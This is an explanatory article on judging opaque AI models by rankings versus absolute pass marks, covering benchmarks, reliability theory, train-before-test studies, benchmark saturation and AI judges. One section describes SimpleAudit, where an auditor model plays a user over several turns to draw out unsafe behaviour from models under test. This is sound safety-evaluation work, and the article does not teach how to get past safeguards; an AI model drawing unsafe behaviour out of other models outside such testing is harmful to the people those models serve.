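# Relative versus absolute evaluation of opaque AI models

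## What does it mean to evaluate an opaque model relatively or absolutely?

An opaque model is an AI model whose behaviour nobody can explain or predict from an understanding of its internals. The large language models behind today's chatbots are the best-known examples. People deciding whether to build on such a model, buy it or allow its use therefore judge it mostly by its results. Relative evaluation means judging that one model is better, worse or no worse than another on some measure. Absolute evaluation means judging that a model's performance or risk is at a stated level, or on the right side of a fixed threshold.

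Suppose three chatbots take the same safety test of 100 dangerous requests. A model earns a point for each request it refuses, and the pass mark is 75. Model A scores 71, Model B 78 and Model C 80.

A buyer who must choose one of the three models, and who cares only about this test, needs only their order and picks C. An engineer who built C by revising B, and wants to know whether the revision did any damage, also needs only the order. Both would act the same way if the scores were 31, 38 and 40. An official who decides whether any of the three may go on sale would act differently, because the official compares each score with a pass mark. A fails, B and C pass, and the two-point difference between B and C hardly matters. If the official raises the pass mark to 85, all three models fail, although C is still the best of them. If the test's designers write harder requests and every score drops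 by ten points, the buyer and the engineer make the same decisions as before, but the official rejects all three models.

C's success is also uncomfortable because the model complied with 20 of 100 dangerous requests. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the pass mark of 75 was chosen.

### Complexity and secrecy

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, says a model can be a black box either because its function is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because its owner keeps it private. Her example of a private model is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again after release. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's predictions, found that the fitted model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that one model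 can reproduce another's outputs while using quite different variables. Age and criminal history both correlate with race in the data, so ProPublica's model could not establish what COMPAS computes, though publishing the formula could have.

Publication does much less to explain a large neural network. An evaluator with black-box access sees only the model's inputs and outputs. White-box access removes this secrecy by letting the evaluator inspect the weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and the internal activations, which are the intermediate values the model computes on the way to an answer. But the model is still complex, and *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) points out that even full access to the weights may not reveal why it produced a particular output.

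Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the machine thinks* adds technical illiteracy to secrecy and complexity as a source of opacity, but this lies with the reader rather than the model, and a course in machine learning would fix it. Secrecy can extend well beyond the weights. According to *Data over dialogue* (2025), developers may also withhold the training data, the training algorithm and the test data. An evaluator who cannot see the training data will struggle to tell whether it included the test questions. Complexity is partly a choice made by whoever deploys the algorithm, and according to *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), the algorithm often performs only slightly better than an explainable alternative.

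### From a score to a certificate

A benchmark is one or more datasets together with a metric, adopted by a research community as a shared way of comparing methods. *More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) takes this definition, which already includes comparison, from earlier work by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues. A score is the number the metric gives to one model, and a ranking is an order of several models.

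Models can be ranked without being scored individually. Huyen's *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us* distinguishes pointwise evaluation, in which judges mark each model independently and then sort the marks, from comparative evaluation, in which judges see the outputs of two or more models together and pick a winner. The public leaderboard Chatbot Arena uses comparative evaluation and computes its ranking from many such choices. This kind of ranking gives no model an independent mark like the 75 in the example.

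A threshold is a cut point, which the testing profession's *Standards*, quoted in Cizek, Bunch and Koons (2004), describe as dividing the score range into categories, here pass and fail. Glass (1976), in *Standards and Criteria*, reviewed the methods that educational testers used to choose cut points and concluded that pass marks could only be set arbitrarily. One of his illustrations comes from a reading test with two questions that measure the same narrow skill, telling the letters "ir" from similar spellings. Of the second-grade pupils in the comparison sample, 56% could pick out the word "firm" and 88% could pick out "girl". A pass mark of eight out of ten would therefore be harsh if the questions were like "firm" and lenient if they were like "girl". Similarly, a score of 75 on a safety test is a different achievement when the requests are cleverly disguised than when they are crude.

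A certificate requires more than a pass. It is an absolute claim strong enough to justify permitting a use, and it includes the conditions under which the claim holds and the chance that it is wrong. Model B's score of 78 doesn't include any conditions. A certificate for B might state that, with the developer's filter on and for English requests of the kinds listed, B refuses at least 75% of dangerous requests, and that the procedure used to reach this claim gives a wrong answer at most one time in twenty.

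### Compared with what?

People use "relative evaluation" for three different practices and can easily mistake a result from one for a result from another.

The most familiar practice is comparing a model with its rivals. If A, B and C come from three firms, a customer can use the test to choose among the products available that day.

Comparison with a reference model has a different purpose. Suppose B has been in public use for two years, and its developer wants to show that its successor, C, is no worse. The value of that finding depends largely on what people learned about B in those two years, which no test score contains. Regulators make a similar comparison when they ask about marginal risk, the risk that a model adds over a stated baseline.

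Finally, an analyst can compare a whole set of almost equally accurate models. For example, a bank might train 500 models on the same loan records and keep every one whose accuracy is within a percentage point of the best (statisticians call such a collection a Rashomon set). The analyst compares these models to learn where they agree and disagree, rather than to pick the best one. If half of them would refuse an applicant whom the other half would accept, the bank cannot justify the refusal on grounds of accuracy.

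Mixing these up causes practical problems. A developer whose new model tops a leaderboard has shown that it scores higher than its rivals there, but the model may still be worse than its predecessor at the one task a particular customer depends on.

### Koyejo's compass and certificate

In *Compass and certificate* (2026), Sanmi Koyejo argues that much of the disagreement about the quality of benchmarks arises because people use the same score for different purposes. Researchers defend the benchmark as a compass, which only has to point towards improvement, while critics in policy attack it as a certificate, which has to justify trust. Koyejo treats each as a claim about which decision a score may support, rather than a property of the dataset, and a benchmark can succeed as one and fail as the other. His main evidence is a replication of the image-recognition test ImageNet, in which accuracy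 fell on fresh images while the order of the models barely changed. He adds that rankings also change substantially under other kinds of pressure, so using a benchmark as a compass requires evidence too.

Koyejo sorts the uses of a score by who acts on it and how that person interprets it. Here is his grid with the three chatbots filled in.

| | Read as a direction | Read as a level |
|---|---|---|
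| **The team building the model** | "C beats B, so the revision helped." | "We do not ship below 75." |
| **Someone outside who must decide** | "C came top, so we can allow it." | "C meets the standard for safe use, so we can allow it." |

Problems arise when someone uses a number from one cell in another without gathering the evidence that the new use requires. This risk is most obvious with the bottom-left cell.

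Koyejo traces the distinction to the philosopher Michael Scriven's 1967 essay on school curricula. In the essay's German edition, *Die Methodologie der Evaluation* (1972), formative evaluation happens while a curriculum is being developed, and its results stay with the developers, who use them to improve it. Summative evaluation is for outsiders, such as school officials deciding whether to adopt the finished curriculum.

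Summative evaluation can be relative in Scriven's text, so formative and summative don't simply correspond to relative and absolute. His officials ask whether the new curriculum is so far superior to the alternatives that it justifies its cost, which is a comparison. Koyejo concedes that the two pairs of terms only tend to line up, and that the purpose of an evaluation sets the standard of evidence. An outsider's question can therefore be properly relative, as it is for the buyer who has to take one of the three chatbots, though not for the official.

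When the decision moves outside the developer, a mistake affects different people. A team that misreads its own benchmark wastes a training run, but when an unready system passes a required threshold, the harm falls on users who had no part in the measurement. A company unsure of a benchmark can also run a small pilot, whereas a regulator often has to decide using only evidence from before release, while developers optimise for whatever threshold the rule sets.

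### What practitioners accept as enough

Koyejo relies on an interview study he co-authored. In September 2024, Hardy and colleagues held semi-structured interviews with 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks in their work or decided against using them. Eight worked in research, eight on products and three in policy; they included doctoral students, engineers, a nurse and a venture capitalist. The team then coded 521 passages from the transcripts by theme.

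Everyone used benchmarks to compare models, and few read the scores as an absolute signal. In research, a better score was the goal in itself, and one team lead said that if a paper "doesn't beat the benchmark, it won't get published". Product staff looked at benchmarks and adjusted their code, but before a launch they also turned to test users, case studies and people who deliberately tried to provoke failures. They often found benchmarks inadequate for the final decision, even those their own companies had built. One developer had never seen anybody launch or hold back a product because of a benchmark. In policy, a research scientist said that a benchmark meant to inform society's response to AI requires an understanding of "the absolute capabilities, rather than the relative capabilities".

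An engineer in the study described a case very similar to that of the three chatbots. Several models score between 70 and 80% on a legal benchmark. Is that good enough for a firm to rely on, or should it wait for 95 or 99%? Does the answer change if human lawyers score only 60%?

These practitioners gave more weight to bad relative results than to good ones. A sharp drop against a baseline could send a team back to debugging or end a project, but teams were reluctant to release a model because of an improvement alone.

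Nineteen interviews are not enough to establish how common these habits are, and the finding about policy is based on only three people. Hardy and colleagues recruited partly through professional networks and personal recommendations, and they acknowledge that interviewees may have wanted to appear competent, which could have made their decisions sound more careful than they were. Still, the split between research and the other two groups, product and policy, matches the kind of decision each group has to make, which makes it more believable than the sample size alone would.

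### The case for comparison and the case for certification

Those who favour comparison argue that absolute standards rest on unstated comparisons. The psychologist Lee Cronbach proposed that evaluators work like an engineer testing a new car, who measures its performance and reliability without asking whether it beats a competing make. Scriven replied that no engineer has ever been interested only in that. People care about a car's performance because they know what other cars of that price and weight have managed. Comparison is often easier too. Scriven suggested testing two chess courses by teaching matched groups with each and having them play a tournament, because an absolute measure of chess skill would be extremely hard to construct. Huyen applies this reasoning to AI models that outperform their judges, since a person who could not score either of two answers may still be able to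 tell which is better. A ranking also needs no pass mark, so it avoids the arbitrariness that led Glass to recommend safer uses of test data, and people can produce one without understanding how the model works.

Supporters of certification point out that permission is a yes-or-no matter, and that the best of several bad candidates is still bad. *Setting Standards*, a paper on educational testing, observes that an examination that passes a fixed number of candidates identifies the most able but doesn't guarantee that any of them is skilled. On this view, opacity makes the absolute level of performance more important. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) describes computational reliabilism, a philosophical position on which researchers may believe the output of a process they cannot follow if it yields trustworthy results most of the time. Ranking first doesn't show that a model meets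 that standard. Glass's critics answered the objection that pass marks are arbitrary by arguing that a mark set by judgement need not be capricious, and that an imperfect standard is better than none where somebody must pass or fail a candidate anyway. Regulators already certify aircraft and medical devices. Koyejo writes that nobody has yet built a general certificate for open-ended AI systems that others could reuse, and supporters of certification take that as a reason to build one.

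## Why can a ranking hold when the scores behind it do not?

When harder requests took ten points off each of the three chatbots, C stayed ahead of B. To see why, treat each score as a sum of three parts:

score = ability + common error + individual error

Ability here means the score a model would average over every test of the same kind. Common error raises or lowers all the models' scores together, as a strict judge or unusually hard questions would. Individual error affects only one model's score, for example when a few questions happen to fall in a subject where it does well.

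Subtracting B's score from C's removes the common error, because both scores contain it. This leaves the difference in ability plus the difference between the two individual errors. Suppose C's ability is 85 and B's is 83, and set individual errors aside. A test that is five points too hard gives scores of 80 and 78, and one that is 15 points too hard gives 70 and 68, so the gap is two points either way. The official compares a score with a pass mark, which doesn't contain the common error, so the error remains and can change the verdict.

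A ranking can hold even when a harder test lowers some models' scores more than others. If one model dropped from 90 to 80 and another from 80 to 60, the gap would double but the order would stay the same. The order can change when errors differ from model to model and are large compared with the gaps between the models, so two models one point apart swap places much more easily than two models twenty points apart.

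### Giving both models the same questions

Every test is a sample of questions, and another sample would have produced slightly different scores. Comparison on the same questions removes part of this random error too. The variance of a score measures how much it would move from sample to sample, and the covariance of two scores measures how far they would move together. For the gap between C and B,

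Var(C − B) = Var(C) + Var(B) − 2Cov(C, B)

The covariance between the two models' scores is zero when they answer different questions. When they answer the same questions and tend to do poorly on the same ones, the covariance is positive, which makes the gap between their scores more stable.

Suppose C scores 80% and B scores 78% on 2,000 questions each. Each answer is right or wrong, so the variance per question is 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16 for C and 0.78 × 0.22 = 0.1716 for B. If the two models answer separate sets of questions, the gap has a standard error of √(0.3316 / 2,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. The two-point gap is about 1.6 standard errors, less than the two or so that statisticians usually want before they rule out luck.

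If both models answer the same 2,000 questions and their per-question results have a correlation of 0.6, the covariance is 0.6 × √(0.16 × 0.1716), or 0.0994. Subtracting twice the covariance from the sum of the two variances leaves a variance of 0.1328 per question. The standard error is then about 0.8 points, so the same gap is about 2.5 standard errors. An evaluator who gave each model different questions would need about 5,000 per model to be equally sure.

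With these figures, B and C are both right on about 1,447 questions and both wrong on about 287, so only the other 266 help to decide which model is better. C alone is right on about 153 of these and B alone on about 113, which puts C ahead by 40.

C's own score is no more certain than before. The random choice of questions could easily move it by 1.8 points either way. If the whole pool of questions is too easy, C's score is too high, no matter how many more questions the evaluator draws from that pool.

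### Relative and absolute reliability

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, turns this reasoning into two numbers. It splits the variation in a set of scores by source. If several judges mark several models, the marks vary because some models are better (model variance), because some judges are stricter (judge variance), and because some judges are harsher on particular models than on others (interaction, which in practice also includes leftover noise). When n judges each mark every model,

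relative reliability = model variance / (model variance + interaction / n)

absolute reliability = model variance / (model variance + judge variance / n + interaction / n)

Both numbers run from 0 to 1. The first measures how consistent the order of the models would be with other judges, and the second measures how consistent their marks would be. Judge variance appears only in the second formula because a strict judge lowers every model's mark without changing their order.

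With one judge, a model variance of 4, a judge variance of 4 and an interaction variance of 0.5, relative reliability is 4 / 4.5, or 0.89, and absolute reliability is 4 / 8.5, or 0.47. One judge's marks are therefore good evidence of how the models rank but poor evidence of their absolute level. With four judges, relative reliability rises to 0.97 and absolute reliability to 0.78.

The relative reliability of 0.89 depends on the same judge marking every model. If each model had a different judge, differences in strictness would affect the comparison, and relative reliability would fall to 0.47 as well. Relative reliability also depends on which models are compared. Among closely matched models, with a variance of 0.5 instead of 4, it would be only 0.5, even with the same judge and marking habits.

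### Three AI judges and a mark of eight

A recent test of AI models on scientific work shows both kinds of judge error. *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 178 opening requests that users had sent to K-Dense Web, a scientific assistant run by the researchers' employer. Nine models attempted every request, which produced 1,602 completed runs. Three AI judges from different vendors each opened the files from every run and scored it out of ten, without being told which model had produced it. The scoring guide defined an 8 as work that a scientist in the field would accept with minor edits.

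The judges ranked the nine models almost identically. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between rankings on which 1 is perfect, was 0.955. They disagreed about level, however. The strictest judge gave an average mark of 5.37 and the most lenient 6.38, which was enough to change how many models reached the 8. Their average marks for the two leading models were:

| Judge | Mark for GPT-5.6 Sol | Mark for Claude Opus 5 | Models averaging 8 or more |
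|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.90 | 6.40 | none |
| Grok 4.5 | 8.01 | 8.15 | two |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 8.20 | 8.29 | two |

GPT-5.6 Sol was both a judge and a contestant. It scored itself about 0.2 points lower than the other two judges did on average, and Claude Opus 5 about 1.8 points lower. A purely common error would have lowered every model's score by the same amount. This uneven strictness includes an interaction between judge and model, which comparing models doesn't remove.

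Brueckner and colleagues also compared models in pairs, always on the same task with the same judge, so that the task's difficulty and the judge's general strictness cancel out. GPT-5.6 Sol beat Claude Opus 5 in 64% of the comparisons that weren't ties. But GPT-5.6 Sol itself judged a third of those comparisons, and each of the other judges put Claude Opus 5 first. The team therefore treats first place as unresolved.

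The high agreement on order is also less impressive because the best and worst models were more than four points apart, and almost any competent judge could rank models spread that widely. W would be just as high if all three judges were too generous or all too harsh, and no human marked any of the runs as a check.

### Where rankings are unreliable too

Judges are only one source of error. An AI agent is a model that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser. It needs a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and turns its output into actions. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) applied generalizability theory to 30,859 attempts at tasks from 22 agent benchmarks. Most of the data came from nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents.

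Rankings of complete systems, meaning a particular model in a particular scaffold, were very reliable, at 0.935 to 0.994 across the nine benchmarks. Rankings of the models alone, from the same test results, were less reliable, at 0.148 to 0.841. A company that buys a model and scaffold together can count a good fit between them as part of the product's quality. But a researcher who wants to know which model is better has to treat that fit as error, because another scaffold might favour a different model.

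The lowest figure, 0.148, came from Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of web-browsing tasks. Differences between models accounted for roughly 1% of the variation in its results, and how well particular models suited particular scaffolds accounted for about 3%. On CORE-Bench Hard, where agents must reproduce the computations in published papers, the shares were about 11% and 2%. The researchers also estimated how similarly two scaffolds would rank the same models on the same tasks, and got 0.852 for CORE-Bench Hard and 0.151 for Online-Mind2Web. Changing the scaffold could therefore largely reorder the models on the web tasks.

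Adding tasks barely helps when the scaffold makes a ranking unreliable. More tasks average out the luck of which tasks the test includes, but each new task is affected by the same fit between model and scaffold. Even an infinite number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of Online-Mind2Web's model ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153, and no benchmark would gain more than about 0.10. The team projects that spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine benchmarks would help more, raising the ranking's reliability from about 0.44 with a single benchmark to 0.75.

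Absolute reliability was lower than relative reliability on all nine benchmarks, as it must be, because its formula has the same numerator and a larger denominator. The size of the difference matters more. On several benchmarks, absolute reliability stayed near zero however many tasks the researchers assumed, even as the reliability of the ranking rose. Hardy, Azam and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks contain too little signal for any reliable absolute score. The benchmarks would therefore be of very little use to an official deciding whether a model meets a pass mark.

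These estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, and many combinations of model and scaffold were missing. The 95% interval around the 0.151 for Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577. For several benchmarks, the data are compatible with no real difference between the models.

### The record from image classification

The best evidence for stable rankings is older and comes from programs that classify images. For years, researchers ranked these programs by their accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and CIFAR-10, which has much smaller images. Because everyone tuned their programs against the same test images, many suspected that the scores reflected how well the programs fit those images more than how well they could classify new ones.

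Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by rebuilding the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 tests. For ImageNet, they took photographs dating from a similar period from Flickr, the original source, and paid online workers to label them under the original instructions. For CIFAR-10, two graduate students on the team labelled the images. The new ImageNet test had 10,000 images and the new CIFAR-10 test had 2,000. The team then ran a decade's worth of published models on them.

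Every model did worse. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The order hardly moved, as these ImageNet results show:

| Model | Accuracy on old test | Accuracy on new test | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet Large | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-A Large | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
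| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

The changes at the top involve models that were 0.4 points apart on the old test, and the new test could not separate them.

Recht and colleagues considered three explanations for the drop: chance, years of tuning, and a difference between the images. Chance was too small an effect, since with 10,000 images it should move a score by no more than about one point. Tuning should have made the newest models fall furthest, because they had been through the most of it, but they fell least. On ImageNet, a model's new accuracy was close to 1.11 times its old accuracy minus 20.2 points, so each point gained on the old test corresponded to slightly more than a point on the new one (about 1.7 points on CIFAR-10). The images did explain the drop. When the team kept only the easiest of their candidate photographs, they recovered the original accuracies almost exactly.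 The error was mostly common to all the models because the new photographs were a little harder.

This experiment changed the images but kept the task the same. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) reviews two studies that changed more. In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues tested 16 models trained on ImageNet on other classification tasks, including CIFAR-10, and the models ranked in almost the same order as on ImageNet. More recently, Olawale Salaudeen and Moritz Hardt trained six well-known learning algorithms on ImageNot, a dataset designed as an alternative to ImageNet. The algorithms brought similar gains on both datasets, although absolute accuracy was very different. In this second study, the order held for methods of building a model rather than for particular models already trained.

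The order of models on ImageNet seems to have become less informative at the top. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) compared models' accuracy on the original labels with their accuracy on a corrected set. The two rose together across the lower-scoring half of the models, but the link was weaker in the upper half. Several of the best models matched the corrected labels better than the original labels did. Once models are more accurate than the original labels, further gains in ImageNet score may partly come from predicting the mistakes in those labels.

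Koyejo calls the 2019 replication a proof of possibility rather than a theorem about benchmarks. That seems right, since the replication shows only that a ranking can hold on a harder set of images from the same source.

### What must be true for a score to mean more

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025, revised 2026) use a method from educational testing to ask what evidence would be enough. A score alone supports very little, so anyone who draws a conclusion from it must state the further assumptions that the conclusion needs ("validity conditions") and look for evidence for and against each one. If the evidence is too weak, the conclusion must be more limited.

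The step from "this model scored well on ImageNet" to "this model is good at classifying images" can be divided into three inferences.

- **Generalization** goes from these test images to all images that someone might have collected in the same way. The model must be independent of the test images, the images must be independent draws from a single population, and there must be enough of them. ImageNet has plenty of images. Years of reuse put the independence of the models in doubt, although the 2019 replication suggests that this did little harm. Nobody can test directly whether the images are independent draws.
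- **Extrapolation** goes from ImageNet to other image benchmarks. Scores must hold up across related problems and sources of data, and a score on one metric must be informative about scores on other metrics.
- **Conceptualization** goes from benchmarks to the task itself. The problem set must capture what people mean by image classification, the data must represent the categories, and the metric must reward real success. People settle these points mostly by argument, not by measurement.

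Absolute scores don't extrapolate from one benchmark to another. A model with 83% accuracy on ImageNet had 72% on a careful copy of ImageNet, so nobody should expect it to score 83% on a different benchmark. Freiesleben and Zezulka then claim only that a model that does better than another on ImageNet will tend to do better elsewhere too. The studies that refute the claim about absolute scores support this weaker claim about rank, because they found that accuracy dropped sharply while the order of the models stayed stable.

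This restriction helps less with conceptualization, because a stable ranking on a metric that rewards the wrong thing still ranks models by the wrong thing. For example, each ImageNet picture has one official label, although by one estimate about a fifth of the pictures have several plausible ones. The official contest also let a model make five guesses and counted it as correct if any of them matched. A model could name the right breed of dog, add "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan", and be marked correct.

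Freiesleben and Zezulka agree with Salaudeen and Hardt that rankings are enough for tracking engineering progress. They set further conditions for deciding to use a model, including two that a stable ranking doesn't establish: the decision rule must reflect what is useful, and it must treat different groups of people fairly.

### Do the rankings of language models hold?

The argument for claiming only how models rank depends on rankings carrying over from one benchmark to another. Rankings have carried over less reliably for language models than for image classifiers.

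*Benchmark Transparency* (Kovatchev and Lease, 2024) studied 125 models on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, and 10 on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. It sorted the questions by features such as difficulty and ambiguity, divided each test into ten slices from lowest to highest, and scored the models on every slice. Difficulty had the largest effect. Scores varied across the slices with a standard deviation of 12.5 points on SQuAD and 21 on MNLI, compared with about one point for random slices of the same size. The models' rankings also showed statistically significant changes, which means that the mix of questions did not affect all models equally.

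In the largest comparison of rankings, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2026), Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt ranked 61 language models on 24 benchmarks. They measured the agreement between each pair of benchmarks with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.52, which means that, ignoring ties, two benchmarks ranked about one in four pairs of models in opposite orders. Agreement was only slightly higher between benchmarks on similar subjects, with a tau of 0.55 for the two mathematics tests.

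The team suspected that some models had an advantage on particular tests because their training data contained similar material. This error differs from model to model, so subtracting one score from another doesn't remove it. To give every model the same preparation, the team trained each one further on a benchmark's own practice data before scoring it on the test questions, a method they call train-before-test. This required 1,464 separately trained models.

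Average agreement rose to 0.76, which means that two benchmarks ranked about one in eight pairs of models differently. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. It reached 0.84 between the two mathematics tests. NQ-Open, a question-answering test that had been an outlier, went from an average agreement of 0.23 with the other benchmarks to 0.74. A single underlying factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores after training, which suggests that much of the earlier disagreement came from unequal preparation rather than from differences in the models' abilities.

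Two related papers also support the approach. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a version that uses reinforcement learning at test time and needs no practice data. It brought the rankings on the same two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MathQA, much closer together, and it preserved agreement between benchmarks that already agreed. *Leaderboard Incentives* (2026) treats benchmarking as a game between developers who want to rank highly. Under current practice, some developer can always gain by changing strategy, so the game has no stable outcome. If evaluators tune every model before testing, then under mild conditions the game has exactly one stable outcome, which ranks the models by their underlying quality.

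Zhang and colleagues say that train-before-test measures a model's potential, meaning what it can do after further training, and that direct testing is still useful for judging a model as it comes. A firm that plans to adapt a model to its own work should care about potential. But rankings from direct tests still conflict, and those are the ones that matter to a customer who will use a chatbot as supplied. Train-before-test also requires an evaluator who can train the model, which black-box access alone doesn't allow. The 61 models were all fairly small, with at most 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so it is uncertain how well the result applies to the largest systems.

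## When does comparing models mislead?

A comparison can mislead by ranking models in the wrong order, so that a buyer who picks the top model gets a worse one than was available. A correct ranking can also mislead if the person deciding needed to know something else. This section first covers the causes of wrong rankings.

### Unequal preparation

Developers know which tests people will use to judge their models, and some prepare for those tests more than others. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt call this "training on the test task". A developer might mix question-and-answer exercises into a model's training text, or pick the training data that most improves benchmark scores. This isn't cheating, which would mean training on the test questions themselves.

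The team tested 56 base models (language models without the extra training that makes a chatbot) on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a mathematics test. They divided the models at November 2023 because developers' reports began to mention this kind of preparation around then. Among models trained with the same amount of computation, the newer ones scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K.

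To correct for unequal preparation, the team used an early form of train-before-test. For MMLU, they trained the models on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, and for GSM8K, on about 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models improved a great deal, some from the level of guessing, while the newer ones gained little. The remaining gap between old and new was small and not statistically significant. Models moved an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking, with a maximum of 21, and an average of 4.8 places in the MMLU ranking, with a maximum of 16. Before the correction, the Qwen 1.5 family looked clearly better than Llama 2 and Pythia. Afterwards, none of the three was better than its training computation would predict.

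Two further experiments make it less likely that heavy practice simply removes real differences between models. In the first, the team gave practice to only some of the older models, which produced a gap much like the one between old and new models. Giving practice to all of them closed the gap. The second experiment changed the format of the questions. Two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, normally check which candidate answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question, and the newer models had no lead on these. When the team rewrote them as multiple-choice questions in the style of MMLU, a large lead appeared. When they put MMLU into the continuation format, the newer models' lead on it disappeared. The newer models were mostly better at answering multiple-choice questions, not necessarily more knowledgeable.

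The correction depends on suitable practice material, and for many tasks there isn't any.

### Tests that no longer separate the best models

Equal preparation doesn't help if the test can't distinguish between good models. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems attainable. If the top models are indistinguishable but may still have room to improve, the benchmark has only stagnated. For example, if five models all score 30%, a better method could separate their scores again.

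Their saturation index compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the uncertainty in that gap:

R = (first score − fifth score) / standard error of the gap

saturation = exp(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the uncertainty, and close to 0 when the gap is large. Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error as if a test of n questions had only √n, so that a few very large tests don't look unsaturated just because of their size.

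Suppose the leader scores 92% on a test of 10,000 questions and the fifth model scores 90%. Treating the test as if it had 100 questions gives a standard error of 4.0 points, so R is 0.49 and the index is 0.78, which the researchers label "high". Using all 10,000 questions would give a standard error of 0.4 points and an index of practically zero. When the researchers tried this alternative on their benchmarks, the order from most to least saturated stayed similar, with a correlation of 0.92, but only 18% of the benchmarks kept the same label. The index is therefore better at ranking benchmarks than at showing that a particular one is saturated. It also leaves out the covariance between models that answer the same questions, so a paired comparison could distinguish some models that the index treats as tied.

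With the researchers' chosen settings, 29 of 60 text benchmarks were saturated, and older benchmarks were more likely to be. Expert-curated benchmarks took longer to saturate. Keeping the test questions private made no clear difference, but only four benchmarks were private, which is very few to judge by.

Saturation, where models score near the top of a test, weakens rankings more than absolute claims. If five models all score 98% on a valid test, an official has good evidence that all five can do the task, but a buyer learns almost nothing about which is best.

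### Tests that define the task differently

Two tests with the same name can measure different things. For example, coreference resolution is the task of working out which expressions in a text refer to the same thing, such as "Marie Curie" and "she", but experts disagree about what counts as coreference. If a passage mentions trees in general twice, some datasets mark the two mentions as coreferring and others usually don't.

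Porada, Olteanu and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges to Evaluating the Generalization of Coreference Resolution Models*, compared two leading programs, LinkAppend and LingMess, both trained on the OntoNotes dataset. LinkAppend did better on four of five other datasets. On the fifth, a collection of English literature called LitBank, LingMess scored higher, 65.5 to 64.3.

Porada and colleagues offer a possible explanation for this small reversal that has little to do with skill. LitBank marks only pronouns and certain kinds of noun phrase, such as people and places, and LingMess tends to propose fewer mentions than LinkAppend. A program that misses many mentions loses less on a dataset that leaves many of them out. More generally, the researchers argue that ranking is also a form of measurement, so using ranks instead of scores doesn't resolve a disagreement about what the test is supposed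 to measure.

### The auditor's part in the result

Safety tests increasingly use one AI model to question another. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) introduces SimpleAudit, a tool for organisations such as Norwegian public agencies, which may need to compare models in a language that has no suitable safety benchmark. An auditor model plays the user and tries to draw out unsafe behaviour over several turns. A judge model grades the conversation from 0, the most severe failure, to 4.

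The team varied all three roles and measured how much each affected the scores, using partial eta squared, the share of variation a factor explains once the other factors are set aside. The model under test had the largest effect (0.52), followed by the auditor (0.28) and the judge (0.25). When the team also let GPT-5, a much stronger model, act as auditor and judge, the auditor's figure rose to 0.39 and the judge's fell to 0.18.

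Comparing models cancels out much of a judge's strictness, but it doesn't cancel out the auditor's influence in the same way, because the auditor determines which behaviour the models show. A weak auditor may never find the request that one model refuses and another accepts. A very strong one can make every model fail, so that scores saturate at the bottom of the scale. With GPT-5 as auditor, the differences among the safe models collapsed. Michael Riegler, one of the researchers, calls this a "Goldilocks problem" in Simula's *Testing AI safety when no benchmarks exist*.

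The eta-squared figures are for absolute scores, so on their own they don't show how much an auditor changes the gaps between models. The collapse under GPT-5 is more direct evidence. The team also didn't measure how much of the judge's influence came from general strictness and how much from disagreement about how to rank the models. Even so, anyone comparing two models should keep the auditor fixed and name it, since a lead under one auditor may disappear under another.

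### Ranking by votes

On Chatbot Arena, the judges are visitors to the site, who type a request and vote between replies from two anonymous models. The site turns these votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that is also common in sports and online games. On the usual 400-point scale,

P(X beats Y) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of Y − rating of X) / 400))

If X has a rating of 1,300 and Y has 1,200, the exponent is −0.25 and 10^−0.25 is 0.56, so X should win 1 / 1.56, or 64%, of the votes between them. The site chooses the ratings that best fit all the votes it has collected. Only differences between ratings enter the formula, so adding 500 points to every rating would change none of its predictions, and a rating of 1,300 doesn't show whether a model's answers are any good.

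The formula can rank two models that have never met, because it assumes that if X tends to beat Y and Y tends to beat Z, then X will tend to beat Z. Voters with different tastes can break this assumption. Imagine three equally large groups of voters:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | Y | Z |
| 2 | Y | Z | X |
| 3 | Z | X | Y |

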